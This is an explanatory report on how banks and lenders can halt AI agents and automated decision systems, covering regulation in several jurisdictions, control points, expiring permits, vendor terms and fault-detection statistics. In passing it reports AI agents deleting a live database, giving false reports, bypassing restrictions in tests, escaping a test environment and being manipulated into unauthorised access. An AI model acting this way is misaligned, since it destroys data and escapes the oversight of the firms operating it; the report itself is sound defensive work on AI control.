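Banks still have to control their agents. They have a general legal duty to operate safely and soundly, and their regulators can order them to stop an unsafe practice. The guidance was never binding, since the agencies confirmed in a 2021 rule that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. But banks have lost a common reference, so their risk managers can no longer point to a federal document when they ask for the budget to build a kill switch for an agent.

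Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of banks' low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, July 2026). That would not obviously relax the requirements for a system that refuses loans or sends payments, since neither use is low-risk.

If the invented lender had no banking licence, the bank guidance would not apply to it, but consumer law still would. The CFPB brought its case against Equifax, which is not a bank, over inaccurate data and missed deadlines, and did not need an AI rule to do so. US law also generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and that period keeps running while the software is off.

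### Singapore's guidelines and SAFR

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on October 7, 2026. These guidelines do cover AI agents, along with generative AI and all other forms of AI, and they apply to all financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of technology rules.

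Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms have to assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them from a system's development to its retirement. Firms may adapt their approach to the level of risk. Managing the risk of a live system implies being able to take it out of use, so the guidelines support a shutdown protocol even where they refer only to risk in general.

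MAS guidelines are not law. According to MAS, a firm that departs from a guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk. A worse assessment can bring closer supervision, so most firms treat the guidelines as more than advice.

The guidelines' parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and capabilities apply from October 7, 2028. A firm would be unwise to divide its protocol the same way. If it names the person who can order a halt in 2027 but doesn't build the switch until 2028, that person will be responsible for halting the system for a year without being able to do it.

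Firms also remain accountable for AI that someone else develops or operates, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A lender could not excuse a slow halt by saying that only its vendor could turn the software off. It would need either its own way to stop the system, such as closing the gateway that sends applications to the vendor, or a contract requiring the vendor to act within minutes.

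An older MAS rule, which is binding, can conflict with guidance to halt a system. It allows each of a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. If a bank halted such a system for five hours to prevent wrong decisions, and MAS counted the halt as downtime, the bank would have broken a binding rule to follow a guideline. A fallback that keeps the service running would avoid most of the conflict, and a bank should settle with MAS whether a halt counts as downtime before it needs to use one.

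MAS and the industry have also produced a framework for AI agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means the period when the agent is at work, after pre-release testing. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records about important decisions. Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that the work is part of BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme for developing and deploying AI responsibly in finance.

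SAFR is directly relevant to shutdown. If an agent needs authorisation for each payment, the firm can stop the payments by withholding authorisation, whatever the agent plans next. But the framework is voluntary. When asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, MAS did not commit to making it so or give a timetable.

MAS may issue more guidance before the second stage begins. It intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Meanwhile, firms can use a handbook with case studies, produced by MAS and a consortium including 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The handbook appeared in March 2026, more than six months before the final guidelines, so firms should check its advice against the final text.

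### The FSB's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board cannot bind firms or governments, because under its charter its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. It described them as a set of options rather than an international standard, and warned that firms following them must still obey local law.

The FSB published its final report on October 15. The practices are still voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), and there are still four on governance and eight on managing AI through its life. After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The additions on agents and suppliers probably matter most for a shutdown protocol, because in both cases the firm may not control every point where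 an action could be blocked.

In one case in the report, a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Firms therefore need a way to stop agents, but switching off an agent's model would not restore a deleted file, so limiting what the agent can access matters as much.

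The tenth practice, on human oversight, comes closest to a shutdown requirement. In the draft, the FSB listed a kill switch as one of several common forms of oversight a firm can choose from. A firm could therefore follow the practice without a kill switch, as long as its other oversight suited the risk.

The practices may still influence binding rules, since national supervisors helped to write them. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and securities firms, addressed its comments on the draft to Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible, and to Ho Hern Shin, who leads its work on AI and is a senior official at MAS (GFMA, 2026). Yet the Federal Reserve and MAS have taken different approaches to AI agents at home, so a firm that operates in both countries cannot treat the FSB's text as a summary of what its supervisors want.

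### The instruments side by side

The table gives the date from which each instrument applies or, for guidance with no start date, when it appeared.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Force | Date | What it provides on stopping | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 14 | Law, explicit duty | December 2, 2027 | Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state | Providers of high-risk AI |
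| EU | AI Act, Article 26 | Law, explicit duty | December 2, 2027 | Suspend use if health, safety or fundamental rights may be at risk | Deployers of high-risk AI |
| EU | RTS 6 | Law, explicit duty | January 3, 2018 | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Investment firms that trade by algorithm |
| EU | DORA | Law, mainly a general duty | January 17, 2025 | Cut network connections at once; contain incidents | Most financial firms |
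| UK | Operational resilience rules | Binding rules, general duty | Fully since March 31, 2025 | Keep disruption to important services within set limits | Banks, insurers, payment companies and the largest other firms |
| UK | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Law, general duty | From 2016 for banks | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Senior managers |
| UK | SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | May 17, 2024 | Consider restricting a model with serious weaknesses | Banks that use their own capital models |
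| US | Market access rule | Law, general duty | July 2011 | Block orders that exceed preset limits | Brokers with access to exchanges |
| US | Revised model risk guidance | Guidance | April 2026 | No binding duty to stop; AI agents excluded | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Guidance | October 7, 2027 and October 7, 2028 | Manage AI risks throughout a system's life | All financial institutions |
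| Singapore | SAFR | Voluntary framework | 2026 | Authorise agents' actions; define when people step in | Firms that choose to use it |
| India | RBI model risk guidance | Guidance | Issued December 3, 2026 | The June draft asked for suspension mechanisms, including kill switches | Eleven categories of firm in the draft |
| International | FSB sound practices | Voluntary | October 15, 2026 | The June draft listed a kill switch as one form of oversight | Any financial firm |
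| EU, outside finance | Machinery Directive | Law, explicit duty | December 29, 2009 | Fit an emergency stop to most machines | Manufacturers |

### Principles or explicit rules?

Supervisors disagree about whether finance needs explicit rules for AI. Those who prefer principles argue that technology changes too fast for detailed law. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, defended the principles-based approach by saying it lets firms apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. The AI Act's history lends some support to this view, because legislators agreed the text in 2024 and then postponed its duties for high-risk lending by 16 months before they had applied.

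A separate argument is that rules should be proportionate to a system's risk and a firm's size. A rule strict enough for an agent that sends payments could be absurd for a model that sorts customers' emails, and a small firm would bear the cost of applying it to both. Industry can support proportionate regulation. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and markets.

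A firm may also build only what a rule describes. A bank could install a stop button, show it to its auditors and never check whether it stops payments. A principle that requires effective control lets the supervisor object.

One argument for explicit rules is that a manager with no clear duty to build a kill switch can always postpone it, because it costs money and earns nothing until something goes wrong. Supervisors tend to enforce general duties only after the damage is done. The SEC punished Knight for its missing procedures more than a year after the router had lost the money. The Treasury Committee similarly complained that firms and consumers should not have to wait for a serious failure to learn what the existing rules mean.

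Explicit rules also help firms that buy their software. A small lender has little bargaining power when it asks a large vendor for its own stop control. Article 14 of the AI Act makes the vendor responsible for providing one, so every lender that buys a high-risk system in the EU should receive one without having to negotiate.

The argument that rules go out of date is much stronger against a rule that prescribes a particular software design or a fixed error rate than against one that requires a result and leaves the method to the firm. Article 12 of RTS 6, which dates from 2017, is the second kind, and it needs no rewriting for a trading program that uses newer AI. A short duty to be able to stop an automated system, with the method left open, would keep most of the flexibility that supporters of principles-based regulation want.

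A good rule about when to stop is harder to write. Article 26 includes a rule on this, but the lender with the broken feed would still need a lawyer to determine whether the duty applied. Principles work better here because the right threshold depends on the product, the number of customers and the quality of the fallback.

Nobody has yet compared how quickly firms stop their systems under explicit duties and under general ones, so both sides argue largely from individual failures, which support different conclusions. Knight had no explicit duty to have a kill switch and took 45 minutes to stop its system. Citigroup's London broker was under such a duty, and its trader still needed several attempts to cancel the order.

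The form of a rule also matters less than the dispute suggests. India's central bank explicitly asked for kill switches in draft guidance, while DORA doesn't mention AI but can still require an EU bank to contain a runaway system. A lender that works in several countries will probably find it cheapest to build one protocol to the strictest standard it faces. From December 2027, that means giving the people who oversee its software for consumer loans in the EU a way to stop it in a safe state.

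## How is a halt built so that it stops the decisions and not only the model?

Switching off a model stops it from producing new answers, but the software around it may keep acting on old answers or switch to another copy of the model. To stop the decisions, a firm has to block cases from entering the system and decisions from leaving it.

Suppose the invented lender prints refusal letters every two hours, and staff switch off the scoring model just before a print run. Even at the normal rate of 150 refusals an hour, about 300 letters are waiting, and all of them go out. A minute later, monitoring software detects that the model is not responding and redirects new applications to a standby copy in another region. The standby reads the same broken income feed, so the wrongful refusals resume. Overnight, a scheduled job resubmits the applications left unanswered during the gap, and the standby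 refuses many of those too.

Financial firms build backups to keep services running when a server fails. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that the same features can weaken a shutdown, because traffic may move, backups may start and queued tasks may continue.

AI agents make this harder because they send instructions to other software. If the lender's agent sends the payment system an instruction at 3 p.m. to pay out 40 loans at 5 p.m., switching off the agent at 4 p.m. does not cancel the payments.

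### The control points in order

A firm can intervene at many levels, from a single network address to a whole data centre. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. For a lender, that usually means blocking one system's decisions and leaving the servers on.

Banks publish few measurements of how fast each control acts. The usual times for well-built software are only a guide, so a firm has to measure its own controls.

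The lender first stops new applications at the gateway, the software that passes them to the model. This normally takes a few seconds and protects new applicants whichever copy of the model would have handled them. It does not protect applicants whose applications are already past the gateway or arrive by another route, such as a file that brokers upload overnight. The gateway should set the stopped applications aside for the fallback. If it returns an error instead, the software that sent them may keep resending them.

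Blocking outgoing actions matters most, because a decision harms nobody until it takes effect. The letter printer, the email service and the payment system stop accepting instructions from the loan software. The block applies from the next instruction, often within a second. It also stops pending actions from decisions the model made before the halt, but it cannot recall a letter that has reached an outside printing firm or a payment that has left the lender. The block also allows a partial halt.

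A firm can make this block easy to apply by designing an agent's work to include a point where the firm can refuse an action. The FSB's June draft suggests keeping agents from direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment, or requiring two approvals above a certain value. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, recommends that firms consider checking a riskier agent's authority at the moment it acts.

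Revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove it has access) stops it from using other systems, even by a route that avoids the gateway. Revocation takes effect in seconds if the receiving system checks a central list on every request. But some systems accept a signed token until it expires, perhaps an hour later. The lender approves 350 applications an hour, so an agent with such a token could pay out 350 loans after the lender revoked its access. Revocation can also leave existing connections open, and it doesn't cover credentials the agent has borrowed from a person or another program.

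Freezing queues and schedules stops the two-hourly print run and the overnight resubmission. It usually takes seconds, though a task that has already started may still finish. It does not stop timers inside other programs or queues at a supplier. Staff should freeze the queues rather than empty them, because the lender will need to know which cases were waiting.

Disabling automatic failover, the switch to a standby copy, prevents other software from undoing the halt, but it does not stop any decisions by itself. It may take minutes across several cloud regions, and it does not affect a standby that is already running. While failover is off, a real server failure will interrupt anything else that shares the same setting, so the lender needs a separate setting for its loan software.

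Engineers then save the system's state for the investigation: the logs, model version, settings, input data, queue contents and, for an agent, its instructions and stored memory. Saving the state can take minutes or hours and does not stop any decisions, so it must not delay the blocks. It also cannot recover data that the system never recorded.

Finally, someone confirms that no more decisions are leaving. The evidence should come from the systems that receive the decisions, such as the payment system's own count, and not from the loan software's status screen. The lender normally approves almost six loans a minute, so five minutes without a payment instruction is good evidence that the block works. For an agent that pays one large invoice a day, five minutes without a payment would not show this, and staff would have to send a harmless test payment to see whether the block rejects it. Neither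 check detects decisions that leave by a route nobody is monitoring.

The lender should start all the blocks with one command, so that the delay is only as long as the slowest block. If a head of risk instead telephones five operators in turn, the last has to wait for the other four calls. Order still matters for the servers. Failover has to be off before anyone shuts a server down, and engineers have to copy its memory before they restart it.

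### The inventory behind the switch

A firm can block automated decisions only on the routes it knows about. According to A-Team Insight, firms need to know where their AI systems run, what data and tools the systems can reach, which identities they use and which business processes they can affect. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's guide to the FSB's June draft, also advises financial firms to consider keeping one central inventory of their AI.

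An ordinary inventory lists each model, its owner and the date of its last validation. A halt needs more detail. The lender's entry for its loan software might look like this.

| What to list | The lender's entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | Website, brokers' link, overnight file | Refusing new cases |
| Ways out | Letter printer, email service, payment system | Blocking actions |
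| Credentials | One for each connection, with its expiry time | Revoking access |
| Queues and schedules | Two-hourly print run, overnight resubmission | Freezing pending work |
| Copies | Live copy, standby in another region | Disabling failover |
| Records | Log store, feed history, model versions | Saving the state |
| Contacts | Who operates each control, day and night | Carrying out the order |

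The contacts are easy to overlook. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation with technical control over a switch may not have developed the technology or own it. If a cloud contractor runs the lender's print queue, the lender needs a phone number that reaches the contractor at night.

Each system should have its own credentials before anyone lists which ones to revoke. If the loan software and the repayments system share a database password, revoking it to halt lending decisions will also stop customers' repayments. The FSB's draft suggests giving every agent its own documented identifier, and limiting agents and any sub-agents they use to the minimum access their tasks require.

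The inventory soon goes out of date. Suppose the marketing team connects the loan software to a text-message service and tells nobody. At the next halt, the lender closes the printer and the email service, but refusals still go out by text. Comparing the inventory with the network's connection records each week would find the new connection.

Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends reassessing an agent's controls after a model update, a new tool connection, a changed prompt or a broader mandate. He also wants auditors to test the agent's whole path of actions, including unexpected ones (Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). For a halt, that means starting the agent's longest chain of work in a test system, ordering a stop halfway through and checking for any actions that continue.

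### Permission that expires

Most kill switches send an order to stop. An alternative, expiring permission, requires the firm to keep renewing the agent's permission to continue. A separate permit service gives the agent a permit that is valid for, say, 30 seconds, and renews it until someone orders a halt. The payment system refuses to start a payment without a valid permit, so the agent can't start any more payments once its last permit expires.

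Trains have long used the same principle, with brakes that come on if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle. The advantage for software is that the halt doesn't depend on a message getting through. A forgotten standby copy will also lose its permission, provided it needs the same permit.

The firm can calculate how long the halt will take at worst:

**Worst-case stopping time = length of the permit + longest single action**

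Suppose the permit lasts 30 seconds and a payment takes up to 20 seconds to complete. In the worst case, the service renews the permit just before the order to halt, and the agent starts a payment just before the permit expires. That payment takes effect about 50 seconds after the order. If the agent pays out every loan the lender approves, it can pay about five in that time. With a ten-minute permit, the worst case would be 620 seconds and about 60 loans.

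The 50 seconds are counted from the order, so they are only the last part of the time to halt. The formula also holds only if each action has a known maximum length. An instruction at 3 p.m. to pay 40 loans at 5 p.m. is a two-hour action unless the payment system checks the permit again at 5 p.m. The payment system should therefore check the permit just before it sends the money. Differences between computers' clocks also add to the total. If the payment system's clock is two seconds behind, the worst case is 52 seconds.

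A fast system needs a limit on quantity as well as time, for example no more than ten payments per permit. Knight Capital's router traded about $2.5 million of shares a second, so a 50-second limit alone would still have allowed $125 million of unwanted trades.

The main drawback is that a failure of the permit service stops healthy systems too. If the service renews a 30-second permit every ten seconds, the agent can keep working through an interruption of about 20 seconds, but a longer one stops it. A permit service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the lender's loan software depended on it and the failures were long, about 4,400 applications a year would have to wait. A Singapore bank would exceed the four-hour annual limit on downtime for critical systems, if the rule covered that system.

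Running two copies of the permit service makes an outage less likely, but both copies must receive the order to halt, because a copy that missed it would keep renewing permits. A longer permit also reduces accidental stops, but it slows the halt. The right length depends on the action. Thirty seconds may suit payments, while five minutes would be short enough for letters that the lender prints every two hours.

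Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning that they block the agent when the control itself breaks. This is sensible for payouts, which can usually wait a few minutes. It is harder for fraud screening, because a bank whose fraud system is blocked must either hold every payment or let payments through unchecked. A bank should not put its fraud system on short permits until it has a fallback that can start within seconds.

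### Why the stop must sit outside the system

Even the simplest scoring program may never process a stop command if it is stuck or overloaded, which is reason enough to put the stop control outside the program.

An AI agent can also ignore a written instruction to stop, because nothing forces the model to follow it. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes how a coding assistant from the software company Replit reportedly wiped a live database at the startup SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Removing the assistant's permission to change the database would have prevented this. The assistant also reportedly produced false reports and records of 4,000 people who did not exist, so a firm should not accept an agent's own statement that it has stopped.

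*Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) reports that AI models have also bypassed restrictions during tests. Even if a firm does not know how likely its own agent is to do this, it can follow the principle in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026) and keep the control outside the agent's reasoning.

The halt should run on separate servers with separate credentials. The agent should have no permission to change its own access, its limits or its logs. Operators also need a way to reach the halt when the firm's normal login service is down, since the fault they want to stop may have caused the outage.

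The agent's cooperation is still useful, because an agent that stops in an orderly way leaves fewer half-finished cases. JPMorgan Chase suggests that, where appropriate, agents should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand their work to a person without losing data. After asking its agent to finish the current task, the lender could wait 20 seconds and then close the exits, whether or not the agent has replied. If staff suspect that an attacker controls the agent, they should close the exits at once.

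### Models that a vendor hosts

Many firms rely on a vendor to run the model. What they can stop on their own depends on how much of the process the vendor runs.

If the vendor only returns a score, the lender can stop every decision itself, even while the model is still running on the vendor's servers. It can close its own gateway, ignore any scores that arrive late, and block its own letters and payments.

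If the vendor's agent works inside the lender's systems, the lender can revoke the credentials it issued, but it cannot see everything the agent has started elsewhere. The vendor may hold a list of pending tasks, and another supplier may be working on some of them.

The lender has the least control when the vendor's platform both decides the application and sends the letter or the money. The lender may be able to stop sending new applications, but the vendor's systems can still send out decisions on those they already have. The lender therefore needs either a final approval step on its own side or a contractual right to make the vendor stop.

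The FSB's draft lists contract terms for AI suppliers that include monitoring, rights to information and audit, contingency planning and termination. These are useful, but a right to terminate a contract is no help at 3 a.m. For a halt that works in minutes, the contract should also require the vendor to:

- give the firm a stop control it can use itself, or act on its order within a fixed number of minutes at any hour
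- cancel or hold pending tasks, including those at subcontractors
- keep standby copies from taking over the work
- preserve the logs and the model version, and hand them over
- confirm in writing what stopped and when
- take part in tests of all this.

If the vendor has 15 minutes to respond to a halt order, its software can decide another 125 of the lender's applications in that time. A firm that can close its own gateway should therefore do so before telephoning the vendor.

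Vendors also change their products. The FSB describes banks that check vendors' release notes for new, unapproved AI features and write contracts that require notice of changes. If an update lets a document reader send emails, the old halt does not cover those emails. Contracts that require notice also do not settle what happens if the vendor withdraws the model.

A small lender may not get these terms. JPMorgan Chase, which has far more bargaining power, told the FSB that effective control of outside agents may depend on what vendors provide, and it asked for policy expectations that set baseline controls for them. If a firm cannot get enough assurance, the FSB's draft suggests limiting the product to low-risk work, watching it more closely or not using it. If the lender cannot stop a vendor's agent, it could still let the agent sort incoming documents but should not let it pay out loans.

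### What banks now do with their agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control of their own AI agents in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and elsewhere.

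Most of the changes are preventive and limit what an agent can access. Four of Reuters' sources described measures such as separating agents from critical systems and getting better at spotting harmful activity. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and adding agents to the systems that already manage staff access. One said banks were limiting how long agents can work, blocking agents' access to passwords and records, and preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

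The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, adds that banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Banks need to find those processes because they can keep running after the agent stops. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. Otherwise, a bank could revoke all the access it had issued to the agent, and the agent could still log in as the employee.

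One source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. This suggests at least some expect to use the switch and have thought about the work it would interrupt.

This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous, the accounts do not identify which bank has done what, and the later articles rest on the same Reuters reporting. "Reviewing" a kill switch may mean anything from rehearsing with a finished one to discussing whether to buy one. JPMorgan Chase is more cautious in its letter, which is on the record. The bank describes a framework it is still building and says that many practices for governing agents are new and not yet applied uniformly across firms.

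In June, before the July incident, The Daily Record (2026) reported that supervisors were already asking lenders about kill switches, human oversight and who has the authority to intervene.

The FSB's draft suggests adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and The News International describes banks doing something similar with credentials and permissions. JPMorgan Chase prefers to avoid the comparison and focus on tracing and controlling what agents do. For a halt, whether agents are compared to employees matters less than whether each agent has its own identity, because a bank cannot stop an agent that uses an employee's login without also locking out the employee.

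A bank cannot switch off the agents that customers bring, because it does not run them. In October, Axios reporter Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that unvetted outside agents were getting into US bank accounts. According to Daly, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked such agents, partly because it is hard to tell what the customer has authorised.

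Here, the bank exercises control through the customer's account. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, blocking that login also shuts out the customer. A separate credential for the agent would avoid this. The FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, is working with other bodies on digital identities that could support such a credential. Wells Fargo has moved much of the risk to customers. Gil reports that its new agreement treats an agent's transactions as authorised even if the agent exceeds the customer's instructions, except where the law provides otherwise.

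### Can a kill switch contain AI that runs in many places?

Some critics think kill switches are out of date. The summary of *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) reads, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." A-Team Insight points out that an AI application may be spread over several cloud regions, model providers and outside tools, so shutting down one site may leave the rest running.

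This is a sound objection to a switch that turns off one model or one building. Cutting the electricity has similar weaknesses. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authorities might struggle to locate the system, and that in two recent events backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

The objection is much weaker against a halt at the points where decisions take effect, because a model may run in 50 places and have only three ways to affect a customer. The lender does not have to find every copy of its model. If a copy in another region approves a loan, the money still has to leave through the lender's payment system, which the lender can close.

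Containment also makes such a halt possible. A-Team Insight recommends several layers of it, including separate access rights, isolated workloads and procedures for freezing queues and revoking credentials. If an agent can reach 200 systems instead of two, the bank will probably miss some connections when it tries to cut them, and cutting them all may interrupt half its services. The access limits that US banks are now introducing therefore make a kill switch more effective and less likely to be needed.

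Even with a halt, a firm cannot recall customer data that an agent has already sent elsewhere, or stop an agent that has moved to computers the firm does not control. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions and more coordination. The lender could still cut off the agent's access to the lender's payments, letters and records, but whoever runs the other computers would have to stop it there.

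## When should the halt be used, and who may order it?

A firm can build a halt that works within seconds and still use it hours too late. The harm to customers depends on the whole delay, because the system keeps making wrong decisions until the last stage is over:

**Wrong decisions = cases per hour × share wrong × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop + time to clear in-flight decisions)**

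Suppose the invented lender's income feed fails for only some applicants, such as those paid through one payroll company. The software reads their missing income as zero and refuses them all. This adds 20 wrongful refusals an hour, or 4% of all decisions, and raises the refusal rate from 30% to 34%. The lender wrongly refuses another 20 people for every hour it spends noticing the fault, arguing about it or looking for the right switch.

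The formula gives an upper limit, because staff can still pull some refusals out of the print queue before anyone receives them.

### How long an hourly chart takes

The simplest test of the lender's output is a control chart, a graph of one measure over time with limits that it should rarely cross by chance. The lender plots its refusal rate every hour. The rate moves a little even when the software is healthy, because one hour's 500 applicants differ from the next hour's. The standard error measures the usual size of that movement:

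**Standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points**

Factories conventionally set the limits three standard errors from the normal value, which for the lender means about 23.9% and 36.1%. A healthy process crosses such limits about once in 370 readings, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. With hourly readings, the lender gets a false alarm about every 15 days.

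The faulty rate of 34% is inside the limits, so the chart raises an alarm only in an hour when chance adds about two more points, which happens in about 16% of hours. The lender waits 6.4 hours on average for an alarm, and more than 13 hours in roughly one case in ten.

Suppose the person who receives the alarm takes 1.5 hours to decide, and the engineers take half an hour to stop the software and clear the queues. The total delay, including detection, is then 8.4 hours. In that time the software wrongly refuses about 168 people, three-quarters of them before the problem is detected. An instant switch would spare at most 10 people, while halving the detection time would spare 64.

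The lender could narrow the limits to two standard errors, which would cut the average wait to about two hours but cause a false alarm almost every day. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a general form of this trade-off. As the penalty for delay rises, the best policy is to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which means earlier alarms and more false ones.

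### Cumulative sums

An hourly chart wastes information because it compares each hour with the limit separately. Five hours in a row at 34% are much stronger evidence than one, but none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up each hour's deviation from the expected value.

For the lender, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

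**New total = old total + refusals this hour − 160, or zero if the result is negative**

The figure of 160 is halfway between the usual 150 refusals and the 170 the lender wants to detect. The total falls by 10 in a typical healthy hour, so it stays near zero, and rises by 10 in a typical faulty hour. If the lender sets the alarm to go off above 22, typical faulty hours take the total to 10, 20 and then 30, which triggers the alarm in the third hour.

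*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, gives a table and an approximation for designing such charts. With a chart designed this way, the lender would wait about three hours on average for a true alarm, with a false alarm about every 15 days as before. If the lender still took two hours to decide, stop and clear, it would wrongly refuse about 100 people instead of 168. This version detects only rises in the refusal rate. Adding a second sum to detect falls, without allowing more false alarms overall, would lengthen the wait to about 3.3 hours.

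The cumulative sum chart detects a shift of the chosen size at least as soon, on average, as any other chart with the same false-alarm rate, a result Bourazas credits to a 1986 proof by George Moustakides. It does less well on shifts of other sizes. In the textbook's figures, a cumulative sum chart tuned to small shifts took an average of 2.57 readings to detect a jump of three standard errors, while an ordinary chart took 2.00. The lender should run both charts, since doing so takes little extra effort.

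The calculations assume that each hour's result is independent of the last, which is rarely true in lending. An advertising campaign that attracts weaker applicants may raise the refusal rate for days. In Bourazas's example, moderate correlation between neighbouring readings caused a false alarm every 38 readings instead of every 200. The usual remedy is to forecast each hour's rate from the recent pattern and chart the difference between the forecast and the actual rate.

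Even a carefully calculated alarm threshold needs testing on real records. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which tested these charts on models for mobile networks, calculated thresholds met their false-alarm target in 113 of 135 settings. In the worst setting, false alarms were about five times as frequent as planned. *KAISEN* (2026), a test of tools that monitor medical risk models for unfairness, recommends no default threshold and instead advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, then calibrating the alarm on the organisation's own data. The lender could run its hourly chart over last year's 8,760 hours. If it got far more than 24 alarms in a year without known faults, its limits would be too tight.

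### Checking what goes in

Both charts show a problem only after wrong decisions have accumulated. A check on the incoming data can catch the broken feed before the refusal rate visibly changes.

In this example, about 29 applications an hour arrive with the income field empty during the fault. The software wrongly refuses 20 of them, and the lender would have refused the other 9 or so anyway. If a healthy feed leaves the field empty about once an hour, an alarm set for five empty fields within 20 minutes would go off by chance about once in 18 months. During the fault, the lender should see nine or ten empty fields in that time, so the alarm would go off within the first 20 minutes about 96% of the time.

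The decision is also faster, because a run of applications without an income identifies the problem, while a rise in refusals could have several causes. If the lender takes 20 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to decide and 15 to stop and clear, it wrongly refuses 15 people.

| Test | Detect | Decide | Stop and clear | Whole delay | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hourly chart | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes | 8.4 hours | 168 |
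| Cumulative sum | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 100 |
| Input check | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 |

Such a check catches only faults that someone thought of in advance. If the supplier sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones, every field is still full and no alarm goes off. A more general test compares the whole pattern of incoming data with that of past data. Lenders often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands, such as ten ranges of income, and measures how much the share in each band has changed.

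General tests need more cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them on census data for 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, and above 250 it almost never did. Small samples cause false alarms because, with ten bands and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each variable, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2.

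The lender receives only about 167 applications in 20 minutes, so it should not run this index that often. Even at the false alarm rate Singh found for 200 cases, it would have almost four false alarms a day. An hourly batch of 500 is large enough. One of the five tests in Singh's experiment rarely gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the real changes, so a low false alarm rate does not necessarily make a test good.

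The lender also needs the output charts, because input checks cannot detect a fault in the software. When Equifax's code used the wrong date, the input data could have been entirely correct.

### Halting before anyone is sure

Suppose the hourly chart raises an alarm at 11 p.m. The person on call can halt the software now or leave it running until colleagues arrive at 8 a.m. If the fault is real, waiting nine hours would cause 180 more wrongful refusals. At £1,000 each for lost business, compensation and case review, they would cost £180,000. If the alarm is false, a halt would cost £20,000 in overtime and lost business from good applicants who go elsewhere.

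Call the probability of a real fault *p*, the cost of a needless halt *C* and the loss from waiting *L*. A halt wastes *C* only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting loses *L* only if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. The lender should halt when waiting is the more expensive choice:

***p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)**

With these figures, the threshold is £20,000 ÷ £200,000, or 10%. At exactly 10%, both choices have an expected cost of £18,000.

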